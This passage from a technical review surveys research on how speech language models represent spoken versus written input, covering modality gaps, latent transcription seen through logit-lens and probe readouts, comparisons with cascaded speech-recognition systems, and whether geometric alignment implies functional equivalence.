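Speech also differed more between languages than text did, except in SALMONN's first layers. At layer 14 of SeamlessM4T and SONAR, text clustered mainly by meaning, but speech still clustered by language or language family, with Hindi near Sindhi. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the variety of voices, speeds and recording conditions, which writing doesn't have. In SALMONN, written Khmer, Armenian and Japanese also stayed apart from other languages. Its 32,000-token vocabulary covers those scripts poorly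 and breaks their words into characters or bytes.

Some of the similarity between spoken languages may come from sound, because names and related words are pronounced alike in many languages, and Wikipedia sentences contain many names. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) reports a test that controls for pronunciation across distant languages, and concludes that meaning also contributes.

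### Is speech further away than a translation?

Lee and colleagues then compared the last-layer representation of a sentence's text with those of its recording and its written translations into the 29 other languages. In SeamlessM4T and SALMONN, the recording was almost always less similar to the text than the closest translation was. They conclude that the modality gap is larger than the language gap in these models. In SONAR, the recording was more similar to the text than the translations were for most languages.

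The comparison puts speech at a disadvantage because it sets each recording against the best of 29 translations. If a recording were just another version of the sentence, on average as close to the text as a translation is, it would have a 1 in 30 chance of being the closest and would score below the best translation about 97% of the time. "Almost always lower" is therefore what we would expect if speech behaved like an ordinary foreign language. To show that speech is further from the text than translations are, the recording would have to rank near the bottom of the 29 translations, or at least below the middle.

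The result shows that in models like SeamlessM4T and SALMONN, at least one translation is usually as close to a transcript as the recording is, or closer, even though the recording and transcript share the same words.

A constant shift cannot explain this, because SVCCA removes it, but the choice of layer may matter. SALMONN's last layer prepares the next text token, and similarity had already begun to fall by that layer, while Wu and colleagues found translations most alike in the middle layers. FLEURS also has many speakers, and the differences between their voices add noise to the speech vectors that translated text doesn't have.

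SONAR was trained to produce this result, so the result is weak evidence of what a language model would do by itself. *FLiP* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a different method, in which a simple linear model extracts keywords from SONAR's vectors in English, German and French. Within one language, extraction worked about equally well whether the linear model had learned from speech or from text. A linear model trained on English also worked well for German and French, but those trained on German or French always did significantly worse on English.

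### Direction, length and the accuracy gap

Lee and colleagues studied models from 2023. Xiang and colleagues made a more recent and controlled comparison by building their own models with the adapter design. They connected Whisper to four Llama and Qwen backbones with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each backbone once in full and once with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The training data was about 637,000 synthetic spoken questions with written answers.

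On VoiceBench, a collection of spoken questions and instructions, the eight models scored on average 25 points lower with speech than their original backbones did with text. About 9 of those points were lost because training damaged the backbones, making the models worse even with text. The other 16.5 points were the accuracy gap between speech and text in the same trained model.

Xiang and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each question and compared the speech and text vectors at every layer. Cosine similarity rose steadily with depth, but so did Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the vectors. They interpreted this to mean that the vectors converge in direction but diverge in magnitude. Both measures also rose in Qwen2-Audio, which was trained differently.

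The rise in distance may not mean that speech and text diverge, because each layer adds to the hidden state and vectors tend to grow longer with depth. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are a distance of 1 apart. If both grow to a length of 10 and their cosine rises to 0.9, the distance increases to 4.5 even though they point in more similar directions. The rise in cosine also needs to be compared with a baseline of non-matching speech and text, since deep layers can make unrelated inputs more alike too. Xiang and colleagues report raw values without this baseline.

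They then tested whether similarity predicts the accuracy gap. Their alignment path score is the average cosine between each text token and its best-matching audio position, over all tokens and layers:

APS = average over layers *l* and text tokens *j* of max over *i* of cos(*s*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ)

For the LoRA models, a better match went with a smaller gap, and this score accounted for 81% of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.81), compared with 75% for the cosine between sentence averages. The relationship was much weaker for the fully trained models, where the sentence cosine had an R² of 0.39 and matching by token did not clearly improve on that.

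These figures come from several checkpoints saved during each model's training. As training progressed, speech became more similar to text and the accuracy gap shrank. In the LoRA version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the gap fell from 41 points after 2,000 steps to 19 after 10,000. Because similarity and the accuracy gap both improve with training, they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

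To test for a causal link, Xiang and colleagues rotated speech vectors to point in the same direction as the vectors of the corresponding text tokens. They did this at either the three worst-matched positions or all matched positions, and measured accuracy on one set of spoken questions.

| Model | Text | Speech | Speech, three positions rotated | Speech, all matched positions rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
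| Qwen2.5-7B, full training | 43.6 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 47.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full training | 41.1 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 53.2 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 47.7 |

Rotating three positions helped in three of the four models. One model mistook "Brittany" for "Britain" and answered that people there speak English, but after the rotation it mentioned Breton. However, the rotation uses the correct transcript, so it also supplies information that the model may have missed in the recording. Rotating every matched position did not bring accuracy close to that for text, as it should have if direction were the only problem.

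Making the speech vectors the same length as the text vectors reduced accuracy in seven of eight tests. Any difference in length therefore probably isn't what limits the models' accuracy, and they may even rely on it.

### Where speech and text converge and separate

Before its own model was designed, MOSS-Speech measured the similarity between speech and text at each layer of an earlier 28-layer system, SpeechGPT-2.0-preview. The score was the similarity between matching stretches of speech and text, divided by a value based on the non-matching ones. It rose through the first 11 layers, levelled off with some fluctuation for the next 14, and fell in the last three.

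The fall has two parts. At layers 25 and 26, speech became more similar to non-matching text tokens, which lowers this kind of score even if the matching similarity stays the same. At the last layer, all the similarities dropped. A raw cosine would not have shown the first change, or would even have made it look like better alignment.

The whole profile is based on five samples, each about a paragraph long. It led the developers to give MOSS-Speech 32 shared layers followed by four separate layers for text and four for speech. When tested without their other main technique, which freezes the text model at first, the split improved results only slightly. Accuracy in choosing the right ending for a spoken story rose from 55.8% to 56.6%, and accuracy on a written knowledge exam rose from 61.0% to 62.1%. Even if the late separation is a real feature of such models, forcing speech and text to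 share the final layers seems to reduce accuracy only a little.

Models that only write text may not have to separate speech from text so early. Mousavi and colleagues tested four models to find the layer where audio positions best matched the right words. On spoken questions, the best layer was 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni and the last of 32 in Qwen2-Audio. The curves were fairly flat, so neither layer is a sharp peak.

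The more important test paired each recording with the transcript of a different one. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means that a position is equally similar to all words. The wrong transcript raised the score by 0.18 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3, but made no detectable difference in SALMONN.

Each of SALMONN's positions covers a third of a second of audio, which may contain parts of several words. SALMONN could still match speech with text at the level of whole sentences, which is how Lee and colleagues measured the match. But because it doesn't match them word by word, it is a poor guide to newer models. Those models also differ from one another, and *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) describes the alignment in Qwen2-Audio as weak.

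These profiles roughly resemble the one for written languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that five languages occupied separate regions in the early layers of Llama 3 8B, moved closer together towards the middle and separated again at the end. Speech shows a similar pattern in SpeechGPT-2.0-preview, but it starts further from text than the written languages start from each other, because its vectors come from an audio encoder.

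### Speech on the scale of languages

The distance between languages varies. In Llama 3, for example, Japanese and Korean did not fully join the shared region even in the middle layers. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, a successor to SONAR, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested both written and spoken input against English text, which makes the scale easier to see. They trained a single speech encoder for 177 languages by pulling each recording's vector towards that of its transcript.

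In their harder search test, the system must find the English translation of a sentence among decoys with small changes, such as "black smoke" in place of "white smoke". The table gives the percentage of errors with the smaller of their two speech encoders. The written and spoken tests use related but not identical sets of sentences, so the comparison is approximate.

| Input, matched with English text | SONAR | Omnilingual SONAR |
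|---|---|---|
| Written German | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Spoken German | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Written French | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Spoken French | 13.0 | 5.4 |
| Written Wolof | 28.6 | 16.9 |

Speech is still harder to match than text, even after training for alignment. Spoken German produces more than twice as many errors as written German. Some of the extra errors probably come from misheard details rather than from how the vectors are arranged, since the original SONAR made almost no errors with speech when there were no decoys. Yet a well-resourced language in spoken form can be closer to English text than a poorly resourced one in writing. Spoken German, for example, is much easier to match with English than written Wolof, a West African language with far less training data.

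How close speech comes to text also depends on the model's architecture. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models* (2026) compares neurons that respond selectively to one language. Speech and text shared 5 to 7% of these neurons in SeamlessM4T and 45 to 47% in Qwen2-Audio. The neurons indicate the input's language, not its meaning, but the difference is a reason not to assume that current speech models have a modality gap as large as SeamlessM4T's.

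For a language with plenty of training data, in a model without explicit alignment training, the best estimate is that speech is further from its transcript than a translation into the most similar language is, and perhaps about as far as a translation into a more distant language. The evidence doesn't establish that this distance is outside the normal range for translations. Explicit alignment can bring a recording closer to its transcript than most translations are, at least in a sentence encoder such as SONAR. When a language has little training data, its speech is further from its text, and the components meant to bring them closer help least.

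This estimate relies heavily on Lee and colleagues' older models. Xiang and colleagues used only English, and Mousavi and colleagues did not compare speech with translations, so their results can't be used to place newer models on the same scale. A better test would rank a recording among many translations at each middle layer of a current model and report both CKA and cosine similarity, with a baseline of non-matching pairs for the cosine.

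## Spoken words that become readable as text inside the model

In some speech models, the written form of a spoken word appears in the middle layers even though nobody asked for a transcript. Researchers detect this effect, called latent transcription, by checking which words individual hidden states are closest to. A high similarity score between a recording of "the train is late" and its transcript doesn't by itself show whether the word "train" is readable anywhere in the model. The most detailed study of latent transcription is *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (June 2026), by Talia Sternberg, Gallil Maimon and Yossi Adi.

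### Models that never learned to transcribe

Sternberg and colleagues studied the interleaved models of Maimon and colleagues and trained several variants of their own. These models use the discrete-unit design. They are built on Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5, have 500 speech units added to the vocabulary, and can continue speech with more speech.

In interleaved training, developers use transcripts with timings to cut the sequences at word boundaries, but they never train the model to produce the written form of a spoken word.

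The main test set has 282 short prompts with one correct completion each, such as "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "a baby dog is called a" and "one plus one equals". A speech synthesizer read them aloud, and Whisper marked where each word began and ended. Sternberg and colleagues used these timings to match each word to its speech tokens, and the median word covered six tokens.

### Three readouts and a control

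The first readout is the logit lens. The second is the latent lens, which Krojer and colleagues developed for images in *LatentLens*. They ran about three million picture captions through a language model, stored the hidden states of the words at eight layers, and looked up the stored states nearest to each image position. They reasoned that a hidden state should be compared with the states of words in context, which change from layer to layer, rather than with a fixed table of input or output vectors. Across 15 models, an AI judge found 68% of image positions interpretable with this method and 24% with the logit lens.

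Sternberg and colleagues used a simpler version. At each layer, they averaged each word's hidden states over many occurrences in ordinary text, then ranked the words by the cosine similarity between these averages and the speech state.

The third readout is a set of linear probes, one per layer, trained on five million speech positions to name the word being spoken. A probe learns its own mapping, so it could succeed even if the model stored spoken words in a format unlike text. The other two readouts succeed only if the speech state is already close to text in some way, which makes them more relevant to shared features.

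The main score, Recall@10, is the percentage of words that rank in the top ten at any of their positions in any layer. This is generous, because a word with six positions in a 28-layer model gets nearly 170 chances. To correct for this, Sternberg and colleagues gave 20 other words of similar frequency the same number of chances. This control accounts for common words that score well just because they rank high everywhere. It doesn't test sound-alikes, so it can't show whether the model has identified "lime" or only something that sounds like it.

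### From speech to text and back

The logit lens ranks text tokens and speech units together, so it also indicates which kind of token a state resembles. In the Llama-based model, speech units dominate in layers 0 to 2. Text tokens dominate from layer 2 to 25, and speech units dominate again in layers 26 to 28, where the model predicts the next unit. When the input is written, text tokens dominate throughout.

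This pattern is weak evidence by itself. Llama has about 128,000 text tokens and only 500 speech units, so even a state that resembled nothing in particular would give more than 99% of its probability to text. Sternberg and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the top 200 tokens, but the larger text vocabulary could influence that list too. Whether the text is correct matters more.

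Much of the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is" becomes readable as text inside the model. During "Kingdom", the logit lens first gives "king" and later the full word. It also gives "London", which was not in the recording. This written answer is already readable in the middle layers, although the model would have to say it in speech units.

The table gives Recall@10 for the Llama-based model with one-third interleaved data. The natural speech comes from 2,100 recordings in seven collections. Scores for the control words are in parentheses where exact figures are available. The logit lens controls were also much lower.

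| Readout | Prompts: current word | Prompts: next word | Natural speech: current word | Natural speech: next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9 | 23.9 | 71.7 | 27.1 |
| Latent lens | 68.1 (14.8) | 41.2 (11.3) | 40.3 (6.3) | 20.0 (6.4) |
| Linear probe | 87.7 (9.3) | 30.6 (6.8) | 89.4 (8.2) | 57.4 (6.7) |

The logit lens also ranked the correct answer to the prompt in its top ten in 41.6% of cases and first in 23.2%. Scores for the next word are lower partly because the next word is often uncertain, since "United" could lead to "States" as well as "Kingdom". The probe's next-word scores may also overstate what the speech model predicts, because a probe that recognizes "United" can learn from its training data which words tend to follow, even if the speech model has made no prediction.

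Stricter scoring reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The logit lens recovers 37.2% of words if the current word has to rank first, down from 61.9%. If the word has to rank in the top ten at its last speech token, the figure is 33.9%. At the first token it is 9.2%, as expected when the model has received only the opening sound. In 82% of successful cases, the word is readable at no more than two positions in a given layer. About 38% of the recovered words stay readable for at least five consecutive layers.

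So the middle layers contain an incomplete transcript, with words in roughly the right places and gaps between them. This is more like the English words that Chinese text yields than the scattered object names that a picture yields. The test doesn't cover non-speech audio, such as the rumble of a train.

### What has to be trained

Sternberg and colleagues then retrained the 3-billion-parameter Llama with different starting weights and data mixtures. Each model had the same architecture and was trained for 20,000 steps. The table shows how often the logit lens found the current word.

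| Starting weights | Training data | In top 10 (%) | In top 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | One-third interleaved | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Text model | Two-thirds interleaved | 49.1 | 65.0 |
| Text model | Five-sixths interleaved | 2.7 | 17.0 |
| Text model | Speech and text, never mixed | 3.8 | 18.9 |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Random | Speech and text, never mixed | 5.8 | 25.3 |
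| Random | One-third interleaved | 2.2 | 15.6 |

Latent transcription was strong only when the model had both text pretraining and a moderate amount of interleaving. The original one-third model scored 61.9, 13 points more than the version retrained with nominally the same recipe, so small differences between rows mean little. That variation is much too small to explain the difference between 49 and 4.

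Training on speech and text side by side was not enough to produce shared features, which suggests that a text model does not automatically absorb every new form of language into its existing features. In this sense the sharing is trained, although no example paired a spoken word with its written form. A plausible explanation is that interleaving often requires the model to predict written words after spoken ones, and the text layers can already do most of this prediction if the speech arrives in a form they can process. A randomly initialized model has no layers already trained on text, which would explain why it gained nothing from interleaving.

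Evidence from translation also suggests that the data has to match spoken words to written ones. *Scheduled Interleaved Speech-Text Training for Speech-to-Speech Translation with LLMs* (2025) reports that performance fell when speech and text were interleaved without word-level alignment.

The collapse at five-sixths is harder to explain. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that too much interleaving may leave the model with too little pure speech and pure text. Only one model was trained on that mixture, so the collapse could also come from a training run that went wrong.

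The comparison is also limited because it used only the logit lens, which can't detect words stored in a different format. A model trained on separate speech and text might still represent "train" clearly, but in directions that the text output layer doesn't use. The ablation therefore establishes that interleaving makes speech readable as text, but not that the other models failed to recognize words. Applying the latent lens and the probe to those models would help determine whether they failed to recognize the words or stored them in a different format.

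Models seem to need less special training to share features between written languages than between speech and text. Harrasse and colleagues' small models developed features shared across five languages through ordinary next-token training on text. Written languages may start out sharing names, numbers and borrowed words, while speech units start with no connection to text.

### "Lime" becomes "line"

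As a word is spoken, the logit lens may first give a shorter word that matches the sound so far, such as "why" for "white", "pack" for "Pakistan", or "tea" and then "teach" for "teacher". The right word usually replaces these early readings, but for "lime" the lens gave "lie" and then ended on "line".

"Lime" and "line" differ by one consonant but have unrelated meanings. If the model had gone straight from sound to the concept of a green fruit, an error such as "lemon" would have been more likely. The mistake looks like a mishearing, which suggests the model identifies a written word before, or at the same time as, its meaning. Sternberg and colleagues offer these cases as exploratory examples and didn't count how often each kind of error occurs.

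*Bridging the Modality Gap* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a speech recognizer built on a language model. The text tokens nearest to its audio vectors matched the transcript in either meaning or pronunciation. Some were sound-alikes from other languages, although the recognizer was trained only on English recordings. The tendency towards similar-sounding words may therefore begin at the language model's input, before the middle layers.

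### The detour through English

Latent transcription resembles an effect in multilingual text models. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2, whose training data was almost 90% English, prompts that asked for the Chinese translation of a French word, such as "fleur". In the first half of the layers, the logit lens showed neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent. The probability of the English word "flower" then rose sharply in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end.

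In both detours, information passes through the form the model knows best before it reaches the form the output requires. But Wendler and colleagues looked for the word the model was about to write, whereas the main result on speech concerns the word that has just been spoken. The closest counterpart to "flower" is therefore "London", a written answer that precedes a spoken one.

Converting spoken "Kingdom" to text also differs from translating "fleur" to "flower" because only the form changes, not the word. Writing the same word in another alphabet is a closer parallel. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) describes word pieces in Latin letters that become readable in the last ten layers when a model works with other scripts. It treats them as a sign of what can be decoded, not as proof of how the model chooses a script.

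Errors also arise at different stages. According to *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025), which tested word translation into 36 languages, models often solve the task internally and then fail to convert the answer into the target language. Mistaking the spoken word "lime" for "line" happens earlier, at the input, so everything the model does afterwards may start from the wrong word.

Wendler and colleagues argue that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, and they doubt that the model literally translates into English. The same may be true of speech, where a "London" reading could come from a concept of the city that lies near the written word.

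This is difficult to settle with the logit lens, which can only show tokens in the model's vocabulary. Each of the 500 speech units covers only a fraction of a word, so none of them means "London". Even if the model represented the whole word purely as speech, the lens would have no speech token for it and could show the text token as the nearest match.

Research on languages gives another reason for caution. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several readouts to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. One readout, which doesn't use the vocabulary, fits a cluster to the hidden states of each language and checks which cluster a new state resembles. In the later layers, the ordinary logit lens suggested much more English than this readout, which favoured the language of the task. The difference was especially clear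 for Llama 3.1, a moderately multilingual model.

Sternberg and colleagues' latent lens partly answers this concern because it compares hidden states directly. However, it ranks only written words, so it can show that a speech state is closer to written "Kingdom" than to other written words, but not whether the state as a whole belongs with text or with speech.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) finds that routing through English is most common for nouns and verbs and in models with less diverse training data. Experiments by Qian and Scherrer suggest that language and content can be separate parts of the same hidden state. When they replaced a hidden state in the middle of Gemma, the output switched to English even if the replacement came from an unrelated sentence or was an average over many sentences, so the English signal carried no particular content. Nobody has yet run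 the equivalent test on speech, which would look for a general "text" signal separate from the spoken words.

### Does the model behave like a transcriber plus a text model?

Sternberg and colleagues note that finding a word in a hidden state doesn't prove that the model uses it. Across their models, the ones with more readable transcription also more often preferred a true spoken statement to a false one (rank correlation 0.70). But text pretraining and interleaving could improve both without one causing the other.

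Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, approached the question of use from the model's answers. The hypothesis is that if a transcript contains everything needed for a task, a speech model should give the same answers as a cascade built on the same backbone, including the same wrong ones. Write *A* for the audio, *T* for its transcript, *Y* for the correct answer and *I* for mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another). The condition is

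*I*(*A*; *Y* | *T*) = *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*; *Y*) ≈ 0.

Once the transcript is known, the audio adds nothing that would help answer "What is the passenger complaining about?", but it can still help answer "How angry is the passenger?"

The condition does not guarantee the prediction, because two systems with the same information can still make different mistakes. Shared mistakes are therefore more informative than similar accuracy.

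Billa compared four speech models with cascades that used Whisper for transcription. For the three open models, one cascade contained the same text model as the speech model. Without this matching, a difference in answers might only reflect two different text models. The main measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

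Ultravox, an adapter model built on Llama 3.1 8B, agreed closely with a cascade using the same text model when sorting news items into four topics, with a kappa of 0.93. If the topics are about equally common, the two gave the same answer roughly 95% of the time. Kappa was 0.75 for judging sentiment and 0.78 for commonsense questions. On the commonsense questions, kappa was only 0.65 when the cascade used a different text model, so the choice of text model accounted for much of the apparent difference between Ultravox and the cascade.

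When Ultravox and its matched cascade both got a news item wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared errors, the transcription was correct but both systems misclassified the item, for example by labeling a technology story as business. Other shared errors began with the same speech recognition mistake. In one case, both systems turned "mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

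Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.85, even though it contains the same text model, so models behave like cascades to different degrees. Agreement also does not prove that the model contains a literal transcript. Shared features for spoken and written words would also lead to the same answers, because the backbone would process both in the same way.

### Is the readable text enough?

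Billa also applied the logit lens to Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and measured the percentage of decoded tokens that appeared in the real transcript. For Ultravox, this was about 1% at layer 16, 15% at layer 24 and 34% at layer 31. Qwen2-Audio peaked at 23% at layer 28, with fragments in several languages.

These percentages can't be compared directly with Sternberg and colleagues' recall, which counts a word if it appears anywhere in its time span. The text also appears in later layers than in the interleaved models. Ultravox outputs text, so its last layers don't have to convert back to speech units. Those layers predict the next token, so some of the readable text may be a predicted continuation rather than a record of what was said. One decoded passage contained "the House of Commons in July" where the speaker had mentioned the House of Commons and a date in April.

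In a more direct test, Billa used the logit lens to read text from layer 31 of Ultravox, then gave that text to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. If Ultravox relied only on this text, the copy should have given the same answers.

| Task | Ultravox accuracy | Accuracy from the decoded text | Agreement between them (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 86.7 | 88.1 | 0.94 |
| Sentiment | 84.2 | 51.3 | 0.14 |
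| Commonsense questions | 66.9 | 33.1 | 0.25 |

A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic, but sentiment can depend on a single "not". Classifying sentiment from the decoded text was barely better than guessing, while Ultravox itself scored 84%. The model must have had information about the words that the decoded text missed, so latent transcription gives at most a partial view of what the model uses.

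### Erasing the words

To test whether the models need their representations of words, Billa used LEACE, which erases a concept from hidden states by making the smallest linear change after which no linear classifier can predict the states' labels. The labels were the first words of the recordings, which gave 159 directions to erase. As a control, Billa erased 159 random directions. Another test removed just two directions associated with pitch and energy. The table shows accuracy in percent.

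| Directions erased | Ultravox: news | Ultravox: sentiment | Qwen2-Audio: news | Qwen2-Audio: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| Word identity (159) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random (159) | 78.9 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 79.5 |
| Pitch and energy (2) | 70.0 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 79.1 |

Billa concludes that text representations are causally necessary. The scores of zero show that the erased directions matter far more than random ones. But the sentiment task has only two options, so a model that had lost all information about the recording could still score about 50% by guessing. The models that scored zero had therefore stopped giving usable answers.

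That outcome is likely given the procedure, because Billa erased the directions at nine layers on every pass, including those in which the model wrote its answer. A text model that can't distinguish words will struggle to write "positive" whether the question was spoken or typed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model needs words to understand speech or only to answer. Erasing the directions only at the audio positions would be a better test, and repeating the procedure with typed questions would show how much of the damage is unrelated to speech.

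Removing the two directions for pitch and energy from Ultravox reduced its accuracy on sentiment by about 16 points, compared with 1.5 for the 159 random ones, even though the transcript should be enough for this task. In Qwen2-Audio, erasing the acoustic directions also damaged the representation of text, so acoustic and textual information are not cleanly separated in that model.

### Noise separates speech models from cascades

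These comparisons all used clean recordings. Billa then added the babble of several speakers at levels up to the loudness of the speech. At the loudest level, the cascade with the strongest components lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on the tasks that need only a transcript. The speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions. On sentiment, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade in clean conditions to 5.6 points behind.

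Billa attributes the cascade's advantage to Whisper's 680,000 hours of varied training audio. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Audio's encoder is derived from Whisper. A cascade also has Whisper's decoder, which has to produce plausible sentences and may repair a damaged word before the text model receives it. A speech model without that step has to recover the word in the backbone.

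An explicit transcript can also cause errors. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), Whisper transcribed the noisy command "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade then chose the wrong action. A speech model based on Qwen2.5-Omni could often recover the intended command in such cases. However, it had trouble with exact words, and in one example replaced "rap" with "rock", a word related in meaning. The examples are few, but they suggest that speech models sometimes retain the gist of a recording without a correct transcript.

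*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* reports that, even without added noise, speech-adapted models consistently do worse on language understanding than the text models they came from, and often worse than cascades. If their middle layers contain a transcript, it is evidently less useful to them than real text.

### Speech generated with a text stream

In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (September 2026), Chou, Zhou and Livescu measured which parts of generated speech improve when a model is trained to generate text as well. They trained pairs of models from the same small text model, each pair on the same recordings. One model in each pair generated only speech. The other also generated an internal stream of text, which ran slightly ahead of the speech and could guide it.

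Chou and colleagues gave each model about three seconds of a recording to continue. They transcribed the continuations and used a separate language model to measure their perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. They also compared the sequences of speech sounds with those in real recordings, using a divergence that is zero for a perfect match. The table gives results for prompts from the same kind of source as the training data.

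| Training recordings | Text stream | Perplexity | Sound-sequence divergence | Similarity to the prompt's voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied real-world speech | No | 183.3 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Varied real-world speech | Yes | 52.9 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Audiobooks | No | 160.0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Audiobooks | Yes | 63.4 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Web text read by a synthesizer | No | 228.8 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Web text read by a synthesizer | Yes | 49.9 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

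The text stream reduced perplexity by 60 to 78% but hardly changed the divergence. Chou and colleagues infer that models trained on speech alone already learn which sounds follow one another but mainly lack a way to form coherent sentences. During training, the text became coherent before the speech did. Training the speech-only model on 45,000 hours of speech instead of 10,000 did not make up for the missing text stream, and its perplexity was still 149. A published speech-only model with about 16 times as many parameters and 240,000 hours of training speech reached 52.6, about the same as the small model with a text stream.

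Part of the advantage may come from the test, because the models with a text stream received a transcript of the prompt as well as the recording. But they also did much better without a prompt, so the transcript can't account for the whole difference. Perplexity is also only a proxy for meaning, since a dull sentence can be very predictable.

The near-constant divergence calls for more caution because the measure may be too insensitive to detect improvement. It stayed at 0.50 or 0.51 for every model in Chou and colleagues' scaling comparison, including the published one with far more data. The text stream made the generated voice less like the speaker in the prompt and lowered predicted audio quality. Chou and colleagues suggest that learning to produce text leaves the model less capacity for the sound of the voice.

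## Whether speech that resembles text is used like text

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* reports that the words of a spoken question can become readable as text in a model's middle layers. Even then, the model may not use the speech as it would use text, and may answer the question worse than if it were written. Speech and text are geometrically aligned if their hidden states are arranged similarly. They are functionally equivalent if the later layers use both in the same way, so that exchanging one for the other leaves the answer unchanged.

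### How similar states can lead to different answers

Suppose a model's hidden state has two coordinates, and the model answers yes if the second is positive and no if it is negative. If a written question produces (10, 1) and a spoken one produces (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, but the model gives opposite answers. The first coordinate, which might represent the topic, accounts for most of the similarity but doesn't affect the answer.

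CKA has the same weakness. It also ignores rotations, although *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that trained networks are usually sensitive to them. Low scores can mislead too. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can fall towards zero between two networks that compute the same function, for instance when one holds many duplicates of some features.

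The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work in which researchers altered several layers to reach CKA values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the networks' behavior. It also covers tests on language and image models in which CKA tracked changes in accuracy better than SVCCA-type scores did. So CKA offers some evidence about function, but it can't replace testing the model's answers.

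### The same question in writing and in speech

Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of the Modality Gap* (later retitled *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*), measured both the similarity between speech and text in four open models and the models' answers. Every question had a written version and a synthesized spoken one. The questions came from SpeechMMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and from BIG-Bench Hard, which supplied 1,000 reasoning problems, with 250 each on adjective order, navigation, the plausibility of sentences about sport, and truth chains. In a truth chain, the model might be told that Ann tells the truth, Ben says that Ann lies, and Cara says that Ben lies, and it has to decide whether Cara tells the truth.

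Qwen2.5-Omni solved 72.7% of the reasoning problems from text and 59.9% from speech. Each problem has two options, so guessing would give about 50%. The gap between text and speech was 37.6 points on truth chains, but there was no gap on navigation. On the exam it was only 3.3 points.

Poor recordings can't explain most of the gap. In a separate run with identical instructions for every kind of input, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 74.1% from text, 61.5% from speech, and 71.5% from Whisper's transcripts of the same recordings, so the audio contained nearly everything the model needed. But the result doesn't rule out that Qwen2.5-Omni misrecognized words in the speech, because Whisper's decoder also helped produce the transcripts.

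Truth chains require the model to track who said what. In the companion study *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the people and write down each claim before reasoning. Accuracy on spoken puzzles rose by 16.4 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and by 24.4 in Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. The method could work even when the model transcribed names incorrectly, as when Qwen2.5-Omni wrote "Cass" for "Ka". Replacing all names in the written puzzles with random strings lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by only 3.6 points, so wrong names alone don't cause the collapse.

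They conclude that speech makes the links between people and their claims less clear. For Phi-4, at least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. It reasoned step by step when the puzzle was written, but 97% of its answers to spoken puzzles were under 30 characters long. The original comparison was therefore between step-by-step reasoning and short answers. Qwen2.5-Omni gained only 2.4 points from a general request to think step by step, which fits the original explanation better. With the lists, it still scored 26 points lower from speech than from text, because the lists had improved its text answers too.

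### Alignment in the middle, disagreement at the end

In the four-model study, Hsu and colleagues matched audio positions to text tokens with dynamic time warping and computed CKA between every speech layer and every text layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the early speech layers did not closely resemble any text layer. Similarity was clearly higher from about layer 10 to 21, where each speech layer resembled a broad band of text layers. MiniCPM-o, another model that takes text, images and speech, showed a similar pattern.

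The rise remained when they used one audio state per text token instead of an average, and it was larger than the rise for shuffled text positions. A check that didn't match positions gave weaker evidence. It compared the final states of 100 questions across the two modalities, and only Qwen2.5-Omni on the exam met all three criteria for alignment. Some of the apparent alignment may come from the matching method, which searched for similar positions at layer 10 or 20 and so probably favoured the middle layers.

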